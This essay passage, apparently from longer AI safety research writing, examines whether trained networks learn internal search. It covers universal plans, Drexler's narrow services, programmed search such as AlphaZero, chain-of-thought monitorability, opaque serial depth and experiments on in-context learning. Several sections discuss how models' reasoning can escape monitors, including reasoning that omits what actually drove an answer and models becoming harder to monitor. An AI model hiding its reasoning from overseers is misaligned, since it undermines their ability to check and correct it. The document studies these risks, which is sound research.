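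Chapman took up one of Ginsberg's own examples, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 360,000 ways to arrange nine blocks. Chapman's program, Blockhead, can copy any stack, and he showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements. Its central circuit has 152 gates. Blockhead keeps a few markers on an image of the scene, for example on the block it is copying and on the top of the new stack. When it needs a block from under a pile, it moves a marker to the top of the pile, puts the top block on the table, and repeats this until the needed block is clear, without having to identify the blocks it removes.

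The 152 gates don't include the visual system that moves the markers and finds the blocks. Chapman simplified that system by letting it read the positions directly from the simulation. The markers also serve as a memory, so Blockhead isn't a universal plan by Ginsberg's definition. And Chapman designed it by hand, so it doesn't show whether training would find anything as simple. Still, a short routine was enough for a task that seemed to need a gigantic table.

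Schoppers defended his proposal on similar grounds. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) argued that quicker reactions were worth the extra storage. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994) rejected the assumption that all combinations of readings can occur. For a world of N blocks, Schoppers found that universal plans grow only as N^3, although the number of states grows roughly as N^N. Going from 10 blocks to 20 makes the plan about eight times as large, while the number of states rises from 10^10 to about 10^26. The plans stay small because their rules contain variables, so one rule about "whatever is on top of block x" can replace a separate rule for every pair of blocks. *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, by Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, later described such a plan as a compact representation of many plans, one for each starting point. The representation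 can be compact to the extent that those plans share structure.

Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He believed Chapman's reply accepted this distinction. Most trained networks are more like stored results than tables covering every situation, so the counting argument is little evidence of how well they can perform in ordinary use.

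But structure doesn't always produce a small plan. In 1994 Bart Selman proved that, under a standard assumption, some goals in the blocks world have no small, fast universal plan that always gives the shortest sequence of moves. *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, by Jonsson and Bäckström, restates the theorem. "Small" and "fast" mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The assumption is that NP is not contained in P/poly, which means that some problems whose solutions are quick to check can't be solved by circuits that grow this slowly. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

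Selman's theorem concerns only the shortest plans. A robot can instead put every misplaced block on the table and then build the stacks it wants. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any solution must move it at least once, so the plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. Slaney and Thiebaux report in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* that programs using near-optimal methods can handle ten thousand blocks in a second, and that their plans are on average well under twice the shortest length. A customer who can accept a few extra moves has little reason to prefer a system that searches for this task.

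Jonsson and Bäckström proved a stronger result for a different set of problems. They took a standard logic puzzle, in which the solver chooses values for n variables to make a list of conditions true, and turned it into a planning problem. Unless another widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no small, fast universal plan can reach the goal from every starting point where the goal is reachable. The solutions are short, with at most 8n^3 + 2n steps, so the difficulty lies in finding them. The theorem rules out even plans that take inefficient routes. But it applies only to plans that must succeed in every solvable case, so it doesn't rule out a policy that solves 99% of the cases people care about.

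Neither theorem favours search over heuristics, because both apply to any mechanism that stays within the limits on size and time, including a planner that searches. Jonsson and Bäckström also show that a mechanism can succeed if either limit is removed. An enormous table arranged as a decision tree can supply the right action quickly if size doesn't matter, and a short program can work out a complete plan at every step and carry out its first action if time doesn't matter. That program does search, but it succeeds only because it has unlimited time.

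In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) found that, for a restricted class of problems, plans that make random choices can be small, fast and probabilistically complete. Deciding whether a problem in this class has a solution is still as hard as it is for planning in general, so some runs presumably need a huge number of actions even though each choice is quick. In their experiments, neither their randomized planner nor an established deterministic one was consistently faster. A policy that computes little per action can sometimes make up for it by taking more actions, but only where wrong moves do little harm and can be reversed.

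### Narrow services and systems that act

The planning theorems are about performance on whole families of problems, so a developer might avoid their worst consequences by giving each system a narrower range of problems. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, proposes something similar in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, such as translation, engineering design and programming, each with a limited task and limited resources. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could keep expanding, and AI research itself could speed up, without an agent that pursued its own goals across all these fields.

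A set of separate services can handle varied tasks better than the toy model implied, because the model divided one training budget among unrelated tasks, while real services can share data, tools and trained components. Developers can also handle tasks they didn't foresee by building a new service when a request comes in. However, the customer has to wait for it, while a competitor's general system might attempt the task at once.

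Drexler's proposal limits each system's purpose but doesn't forbid search. A narrow service that designs computer chips could still compare millions of layouts. The proposal supports the case for heuristics only indirectly, because a narrow task is more likely to have a good ready-made policy. Whether narrowing the task also keeps training from producing learned search is a separate question.

The main economic objection is older than the proposal. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen criticized the idea of building AI systems that only give information and leave all the actions to people. Gwern argued that a system that acts for itself is faster and cheaper because nobody has to approve each step. In fields such as financial trading, the delay from waiting for approval could alone decide who wins. Gwern also argued that choosing its own actions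 makes a system better at thinking. It can decide which examples to learn from, how long to work on a hard problem, when to consult a database or run a program, and even how to improve its own design. A passive tool has to do without these choices or wait for people to make them. Gwern therefore expects developers who restrict their systems to giving information to lose to those who don't.

By the same argument, people will probably be too slow at deciding which of Drexler's services should do what, so developers will want to train a system to decide for them. This is plausible, and it would bring back much of the generality that the services were supposed to avoid. But the system wouldn't necessarily need learned search. It could be a heuristic policy that controls its own computation, having learned from experience to use a calculator for some questions and spend another hour on others,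 by habit and without comparing the alternatives.

The planning researcher Nils Nilsson had suggested a similar arrangement, in which one of the actions in a universal plan could be "plan". The robot would react immediately in familiar situations and call a planner in the others. Ginsberg agreed that this gets around the problem, but thought it reduced the universal plan to a way of storing plans the robot already had. A ban that covers only learned search would still allow Nilsson's arrangement, as long as programmers wrote the planner.

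## The case for keeping the search outside the learned network

Programmers can write a planner that calls a trained network, as they do in game-playing programs. The whole system then searches, but the network doesn't have to, which is a compromise between banning search and leaving it to training. Language models can do something loosely similar by comparing their options in written text. Programmers don't write that search procedure, but people can at least read its steps.

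### How a programmed search uses a network

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The tree search starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into the score of every move that led there. After hundreds of repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

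On the way down the tree, the program always picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

The program next explores the move with the highest value of Q + cP√N/(1 + n), where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant the programmers choose. For example, if c is 1, the network might give one move a probability of 60% and another 10%. The program has tried the first move 90 times with an average result of 0.50, and the second 9 times with an average of 0.55. The formula gives about 0.57 for the first and 0.65 for the second, so the program looks further into the move to which the network gave a low probability. The search can therefore correct the network's initial estimates, and the same network plays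 better with the search than without it.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that building search into the program, which they call hard-coded optimization, might reduce the benefit of learned search. They thought a network trained to play chess well without a programmed search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. If the program already has one, learning another would improve its play less.

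Built-in search also gives programmers more control over the goal. In a learned optimizer, nobody knows which weights hold the objective. In AlphaZero, the objective is the network's estimate of a game's result, which programmers can train directly on how games turned out. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training then penalises wrong predictions even when they would have led to good play. They add that this doesn't guarantee the right goal in unfamiliar situations, because many estimates can agree on all the training data.

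### Who will write the planner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers will write the inner algorithm themselves anyway, because finding it by an outer search would take too much computing. His 2021 essay objects to treating evolution as a model of how people will build advanced AI. Evolution was an outer search that found an inner algorithm, the human brain's way of learning and planning. Such a search has to run each candidate algorithm long enough to see how well it learns. If each run took a month, for example, and the search needed a million candidates, the total would be more than 80,000 years of computing. Programmers can take a shortcut that evolution could not, by designing the algorithm by hand and leaving only a few settings to automated search.

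If Byrnes is right, a ban on learned search would do little harm to competitiveness, because developers already have a more efficient way to get search. But his argument is strongest for algorithms that take a long time to evaluate. A search that runs within a single pass finishes in a fraction of a second, and gradient descent can adjust it after every batch of examples. His argument also depends on programmers being able to write a general-purpose planner, and so far they have written planners mainly for problems with clear rules.

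Programmers can give a chess program the exact rules of the game, but someone planning a product launch has no such rules. The options are practically unlimited, nobody can compute their consequences, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the launch succeeded.

A program that searches over plans of this kind must get nearly everything from the trained model. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, the program prompts a language model to propose several next steps and evaluate them, then continues from the better ones. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) comment in *Beyond A\** that techniques like this and step-by-step prompting are often effective but can also worsen performance, and that a technique that helps on one set of problems may not help on another.

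The case for programmed search is stronger where something other than the model can check the work. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for olympiad geometry problems, combines a language model with a programmed engine that derives consequences by fixed rules. Software tests and proof checkers can play a similar role in programming and mathematics. A ban on learned search would probably hurt most in these fields, so programmed search can substitute for it in some of the places that need a substitute. Elsewhere, the program mostly organizes the model's own guesses. Searching through more plans won't help much if the model judges them badly, and a model that judges them well may do so by working through alternatives internally.

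### Why writing gives a model more steps

For open-ended work, developers more often rely on written reasoning, which needs no programmed list of options. Its main advantage comes from how transformers are built. A transformer processes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from the layer below, for the current token and earlier ones, but not from the layers above. So however long the input is, a chain of steps that each depend on the last can't be longer than the stack. *Opaque serial depth*, a short explainer, quotes Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who calls today's transformers wide but shallow because they do a lot of work in parallel and few steps in sequence.

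Each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer, and a new chain of steps can start from it. If we count one step per layer, a model with 100 layers can do 100 steps in sequence before it writes anything. If it writes 1,000 tokens, it can do up to 100,000 steps.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use the term opaque serial depth for the longest computation a network can do without readable intermediate steps. In an ordinary transformer, this is roughly the number of layers. According to *Opaque serial depth*, if a different design also passed each token's results to the next token within a layer, the depth would grow to roughly the number of layers plus the number of tokens, or 1,100 unreadable steps in this example. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the idea into a measure that AI companies could publish about their designs.

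*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes written reasoning as the working memory that a transformer needs for long reasoning. This is the best reason to expect long plans to appear in the text. A search that compares many options and what might follow from each needs many sequential steps, and a model with a limited number of layers has to write some of them down.

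A model's written reasoning can be necessary for its answer and still leave out something important. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. On difficult medical diagnoses that required written reasoning, the patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. A reader might see which diagnoses the model compared without seeing everything that led it to choose one.

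Written reasoning may also make learned search more common. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network that can save information and return to it has more time to compute, which favours learned optimizers. They were discussing networks with an internal memory, but text can serve the same purpose. A developer who relies on written reasoning therefore probably does not prevent learned search, but is betting that most of it will happen where people can see it.

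### A transformer that writes out its search

Searchformer, which Lehnert and colleagues built at Meta in 2024, is a very clear example of a transformer that searches by writing text. It is tiny compared with current language models and solves only puzzles, but it writes out every step, so anyone can count them.

The researchers started from the route-finding algorithm A*, which keeps a list of positions to explore. For each position, it adds the distance from the start to an estimate of the distance remaining, then explores the position with the lowest total. They ran A* on mazes and on Sokoban puzzles, in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They recorded each step as a line of text giving the position, the two distances, and whether A* had just added the position to the list or finished with it. They trained some transformers to write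 this whole record followed by the plan, and others to write only the plan.

In the mazes, writing out the search helped most when there were 100,000 training examples or fewer, or when the mazes were large. Even the smallest model that wrote out its search, with 15 million weights, did better than a much larger one that wrote only plans. The plan-only models caught up with the weakest searching model only when trained on enough examples.

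The differences were smaller in Sokoban, where Lehnert and colleagues tested the models on 200 puzzles that were not in the training data.

| What the model writes | Weights | Puzzles solved | Solved with the best possible plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search and plan | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Shortened search and plan (Searchformer) | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
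| Plan only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Search and plan | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Plan only | about 750 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

The model that wrote out its search had 175 million weights and found the best plan about as often as a plan-only model with four times as many. The one-point difference is within the margin of error. Writing out the search gave no advantage at that size for solving the puzzle by any route. As in the blocks world, search mattered mainly for finding the best plan.

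Writing out the search made the models' output 10 to 100 times longer. The largest plan-only model has about 17 times as many weights as the smallest model in the table, so it needs roughly 17 times as much computation per token. The small searching model therefore takes less computation to run than the large one if its output is 10 times longer, but about six times as much if its output is 100 times longer. The search records can also grow exponentially with the length of the best plan, so training on them can take a lot of computation.

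To shorten the search records, the researchers had the 45-million-weight model write 32 attempts at each training puzzle. They kept the shortest attempt that ended in a best possible plan, if it was shorter than the original record, and trained the model further on the resulting records. After three rounds, the model used 26.8% fewer search steps than A* and solved more puzzles than before. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped imitating A* and discovered a more efficient way to plan.

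The experiment shows how learned search can take place almost entirely in readable text. But the last stage rewarded the model for writing less, which it could do either by searching more efficiently or by doing more of the search inside the network, and the length of the text doesn't show which happened. Developers who pay for every token also have a reason to prefer short reasoning.

### What models can do without writing

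Searchformer's training data included the steps of a search, so it had to write them. A general language model doesn't have to write out its steps, and how much of its reasoning appears in text depends partly on how much it can do without text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) separately examined how pretraining, network architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect this.

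The researchers measured how capable a model is when it has to answer without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. They describe both measures as imperfect proxies for how much a person or another AI system could learn about a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. The first measure is more relevant here because it indicates how much computation a network can do where nobody can read it.

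Better pretraining increased this ability. OpenAI measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing out their steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this strong correlation and wants every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. The proposed measure is a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning, judged by how long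 the task takes people.

This matters for competition because pretraining had contributed little for several years and has recently sped up. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason in writing. Perplexity has been improving again since GPT-5.3, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2. The same commentary notes that changes in tokenization may have affected the comparison and that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on. If the trend is real, written reasoning was for years the main way to make these models more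 capable, and now the networks themselves are also improving quickly.

Some architectural changes had a similar effect in OpenAI's study. The looped transformer, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, could plausibly have this effect. It runs the same layers several times before writing each token. Running 20 layers five times, for example, gives a chain of 100 steps with the weights of only 20 layers. Looping also weakens an earlier reason to doubt that single-pass networks learn to search, which was that an ordinary network has to learn each repetition of a procedure separately.

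Astra is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning, according to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A multi-hop question requires the model to find one fact before it can look for the next, such as the capital of the country where a certain scientist was born. On one set of questions in the post, Sol did badly throughout, while Astra did well on some and failed others. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives two possible explanations for this sort of change. One is greater general capability, which leaves a model with fewer mistakes to correct in writing. The other is extra unwritten computation from the loops.

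These results show that the stack of layers is becoming less of a limit, and the argument that long plans have to appear in the text depends on that limit. They don't show that the networks search internally. Following a chain of facts, like long division, takes several steps in sequence but doesn't involve comparing alternatives.

### What it costs to rely on longer reasoning

A developer who wants more of the reasoning in text can use a smaller model and let it write for longer. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* estimated what developers lose by doing this. The researchers trained a series of models with pretraining compute that varied by up to a factor of about a hundred. They trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems, then tested each at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models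 of equal capability.

*Monitoring Monitorability* measures how informative a model's reasoning is by having another model read it and predict facts about the first model's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the reader correctly detects, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the reader correctly identifies. A reader that gets 90% of the first group and 80% of the second right would score 0.72.

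A smaller model reasoning at length could reach about the same capability as a large model reasoning briefly, and its reasoning was more informative. However, the smaller model needs more computation every time someone uses it. If the developer used that extra computation to let the large model reason for longer, the large model would be slightly more capable but much harder to monitor. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up by choosing the smaller model the monitorability tax.

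The total computation depends on how many more tokens the smaller model has to write. For example, if each token takes a tenth of the computation but the model needs 30 times as many tokens, the total is three times as high, which is a tax of 200% by Leike's measure. The customer may also have to wait longer, because the model writes its tokens one after another. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison. It also trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend, so it is uncertain exactly how many extra tokens make up for a given reduction in size.

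Using a smaller model that writes more seems most useful to a developer who would otherwise run a large model at low effort. A developer who already runs the largest available model at full effort may find no smaller model that can match it by writing more, which is a disadvantage in competing for the hardest and most valuable work. The tests also covered mathematics, science and coding problems similar to those in training, and OpenAI cautions that the trade-off could change on unfamiliar problems.

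In 2025 the company found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, but the Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra is less monitorable than earlier models. If this trend continues, a developer will have to accept a larger competitive disadvantage to keep reasoning as readable as it was.

### The network can still learn to search

The main objection to both forms of external search is that nothing in them stops the network from also learning a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that built-in search might make this less useful, and their own toy model doesn't support even that without a further assumption. Suppose the programmed search contributes y bits to every task. The total for each task becomes

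(P − f(x))/N + x + y,

and the value of x that makes this largest is the same whatever y is. Training has just as much reason as before to build a search inside the network. Programmed search reduces that incentive only if it rules out the same options as the learned search would, or if the system is already so good that further improvement hardly matters.

In chess, a search learned by the network would partly overlap with the program's tree search. If the network looked two moves ahead from the current position, it would mostly repeat what the tree search was about to do. But the program also runs the network at the ends of the branches, where the tree search stops. Looking two moves ahead from there would in effect extend those branches by two moves. A developer might do better with a smaller, faster network and a larger tree. Gradient descent can't find this design because it doesn't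 change the network's size.

AlphaZero's training may even encourage the network to search internally. Lehnert and colleagues mention that AlphaZero's developers use the tree search to improve the network. Training adjusts the network to suggest, in a single pass, the moves that the search chose after examining hundreds of positions. The network could do this by recognizing patterns or by running some compressed search.

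The objection is harder to answer for language models, because the improvements that make them more capable also increase what they can do without writing out their reasoning. A developer could avoid loops and pay for longer reasoning from a smaller model, but giving up better pretraining would be a far greater sacrifice. Pachocki argues that most other methods in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so a developer who held back on pretraining would fall behind in nearly everything the model does.

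## Do varied tasks and the need to generalize produce learned optimizers?

The toy model of diversity predicts that training will rely more on general procedures as the number of tasks grows. This is hard to test in a large language model, because nobody can count the tasks in its training data or work out the best possible answer to each. Several groups have instead trained small transformers on statistics problems, where they control the number of tasks and can calculate the best possible answer exactly.

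### Remembering tasks or fitting them

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression tasks. Each task has eight hidden coefficients. The transformer receives an input of eight numbers and an output, which is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus random noise. After up to 15 of these pairs, it has to predict the output for one more input. Its weights don't change while it does this. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and language models also show it when they pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

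A transformer could make these predictions in two ways. It could remember every task from training, check how well each one fits the pairs so far, and predict with a weighted average of them. If a task's squared errors add up to S and the noise has variance σ², that task gets a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), so tasks that fit badly soon stop counting. Or it could calculate the coefficients from the pairs alone, using a standard formula called ridge regression:

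(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

X is the table of inputs, y is the list of outputs and I is the identity matrix. Remembering the training tasks is the best possible strategy for those tasks, while ridge regression is best for new tasks of the same kind.

Suppose, for example, that there is only one coefficient, which was 1 or 3 in the training tasks and is 2.2 in a new task. The transformer sees four examples, each with an input of 1 and an output of 2.2, and the noise variance is 0.25. Remembering the training coefficients gives an estimate of almost exactly 3, because 3 fits better than 1, and further examples won't improve it. Ridge regression gives 2.07 after four examples and 2.17 after sixteen.

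Neither strategy is a clear case of search. Ridge regression is a direct calculation, like Gauss-Jordan elimination. Remembering is closer to search because it scores a list of candidates, although training has already fixed the list.

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' main model, which had eight layers, did as well as possible on those tasks and poorly on new ones, as it would if it had memorized the training tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. To find where one strategy replaces the other, they gave the model more examples of each task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra examples encouraged memorization, as one would expect. Above the threshold, they made the model more like ridge regression. It then did as well as ridge regression even on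 tasks far from any in its training data, although memorizing would have given it a lower error on the training tasks.

A smaller model with four layers had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold rose with the number of coefficients, from roughly 16,000 tasks for 8 coefficients to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. This increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities, which is exponential in the number of coefficients.

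A rough calculation shows how much accuracy a network would lose by only memorizing tasks. With eight coefficients, always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 8, excluding noise. Ridge regression reduces this to about 0.3 after 15 examples. A network that only memorizes eventually picks the stored task closest to the new one, which leaves an error of about 4 with 64 stored tasks and about 0.9 with 32,768. It would need a few million stored tasks to reach 0.3, and 16 times as many for each further halving of the error. With 32 coefficients, each halving would take about 65,000 times as many.

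In this setting, a network without the general procedure does badly on new tasks, and adding training tasks cannot realistically make up for that. But a ban on learned search in the narrow sense would still allow ridge regression. The experiments support the idea that variety leads training to produce general methods, but they weaken the argument that new tasks require search. When tasks share a direct method, a network can learn it and handle new ones without comparing options.

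### Why the general method wins, and for how long

A transformer above the threshold uses a strategy with a higher training error than it could have had. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade between accuracy and complexity. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification problem, and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. In all three settings, the models behaved like one of the same two strategies or a blend of them. Their formula for the logarithm of the odds in favour of remembering is

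γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the error of remembering is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex remembering is. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence builds up, and a third constant, inside ΔK, sets how heavily complexity counts.

Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the transformer uses the simpler general method. As N grows, accuracy counts for more, and remembering can replace the general method. A longer list of tasks makes remembering more complex and delays the change. If α is 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK quadruples the training needed for the change. With only its three constants fitted to data, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used for fitting.

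Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of each strategy by compressing the code and data it needs. In these small settings, description length does predict which strategy a transformer learns, though Vendrov had doubted that the simplicity gradient descent favours has much to do with short descriptions. The result relies on an assumption about how program length relates to how complex a strategy is for a transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues call this assumption a crucial limitation, so the result supports the compression argument moderately at best.

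The same work suggests that the general method might not last. With a moderate number of tasks, networks often learned it first and then shifted to remembering as training continued. Raventós and colleagues had found no such reversal above their threshold, even when they trained a small model four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues disagree, because they saw a slow drift back towards remembering even with many tasks. The time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks, though, and could become practically infinite once the two strategies give nearly the same answers. Wider networks also remembered more, because the penalty on complexity shrank as width increased. A developer with a very large network may therefore be able to rely on stored answers for longer than the compression argument suggests, at least for tasks that keep recurring in training.

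### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A transformer can give the same answers as ridge regression without using that formula. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel et al., 2023) examined how transformers might compute such answers. In the simplest experiments, each value in a sequence was a linear function of the one before, and every sequence had a different function. To predict the next value, a transformer had to estimate the function from the sequence so far. Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that it did this by using gradient descent to adjust a small linear model that exists only in its activations (the intermediate results it computes as it processes the sequence), without changing its weights.

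They first proved that a single layer of simplified attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error. More layers allow more steps. In the example with a coefficient of 2.2, if the estimate started at 0 and every step removed half the remaining error, the estimate would be 1.1 after the first layer, 1.65 after the second and 1.93 after the third.

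Single-layer networks learned almost exactly this. Their weights had the predicted pattern, and their error fell to the level that one step of gradient descent achieves. The evidence for standard transformers with several layers is less direct. Researchers trained probes, which are simple linear formulas, to predict the next value in the sequence from a layer's activations. The probes became more accurate from layer to layer and as the sequence got longer, as they should if the network keeps refining an estimate, but other gradual methods would produce that pattern too. Transformers with three and seven layers also made almost the same errors as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm, respectively. This is stronger evidence because von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm for accuracy and not to resemble the transformers.

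They call this a mesa-optimizer, and it arguably fits the 2019 definition, since training produced it and it reduces an error that one can write down. But it adjusts a model of the data rather than choosing between actions, and its objective is only to predict the sequence well. These experiments don't show a transformer pursuing an outcome in the world, as the agent that headed for red objects did.

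### What building the optimizer in adds

If transformers benefit from fitting a model in small steps, a layer that fits it perfectly should do better. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer, the mesa-layer, which finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on the sequence so far, plus a small penalty for large coefficients. A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer predicted better than any other network they tested, including standard transformers with seven layers.

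The original mesa-layer was too slow to train for large language models. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) introduced a faster version and trained language models of up to 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens. MesaNet replaces a transformer's attention layers with mesa-layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of attending to each one. They compared it with a transformer and several other networks that keep such a summary, using the same number of weights and the same training data for every model. The strongest of those other networks, Gated DeltaNet, makes one small correction per token, while MesaNet solves the whole fitting problem.

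| Model (1 billion weights) | Reasoning that needs longer context | Recalling facts from the prompt | Unscrambling words from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MesaNet | 45.0% | 41.8% | 10.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8% | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| Transformer | 45.5% | 52.3% | 7.0% |

MesaNet's average perplexity was 13.79, about the same as the transformer's and slightly better than Gated DeltaNet's 13.87, so solving the fitting problem in full helped a little. It didn't make up for losing the transformer's ability to look back at the exact text, and that loss seems to explain the large gap in recall. The improvement also required more computation. With 30 solver steps, a mesa-layer needs roughly 30 times as many operations as the simplest layers of this type, although a rule for stopping early reduced the average to about nine steps without hurting performance.

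We can infer little from these figures about how well a transformer would do if it couldn't fit models to its input at all, because the ordinary transformer in the comparison could have learned to do so during training. MesaNet does show a limit on what programmers gain by building an optimizer in. They write the solver, but training determines what problem each layer solves. In AlphaZero, by contrast, programmers choose the goal of the search. Von Oswald and colleagues relate their design to mesa-optimization because it learns its objectives in training.

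### What an agent with many goals has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must know the probabilities of what follows each action in each situation, which they call a world model. This counts against one objection to the case for search, that a network may not know the consequences of its options well enough to compare them.

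Their theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. There are at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results never change. The agent always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this sort, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

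√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.007 for goals with 10,001. Even an agent that performs far below the optimum must have an accurate model of its world if it can handle long enough goals.

The proof in effect offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent can aim for the door to open at most 60 times in 100 pulls, or more than 60 times, and must commit to one goal with its first action. A competent agent picks the more likely result. An observer can repeat the offer with other numbers until the agent's choice changes. If it changes at around 70, the observer can infer, without looking inside the agent, that the door opens about 70% of the time.

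The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action while its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's conditions may be stricter than necessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state. It also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

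An agent can have a world model without using it to search. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows a model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. An observer could extract the probabilities in the same way from one of Schoppers's universal plans, extended to cover many goals, even though such a plan never compares options.

The theorem therefore answers only part of the objection. It makes learned search more plausible in general agents, because they must have the knowledge a search would need whether or not they search. But it doesn't show that training will produce the search, and a ban on search wouldn't have to remove the knowledge.

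### When language models plan ahead

Language models are a more realistic test because developers train them on extremely varied text. A language model writes one token at a time, but it may choose some words to prepare for a later one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for calling this planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning). The same representation must also shape the words in between so that they lead up to the later word (backward planning).

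The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, the model already had active features for both "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, changing the words before the rhyme as well.

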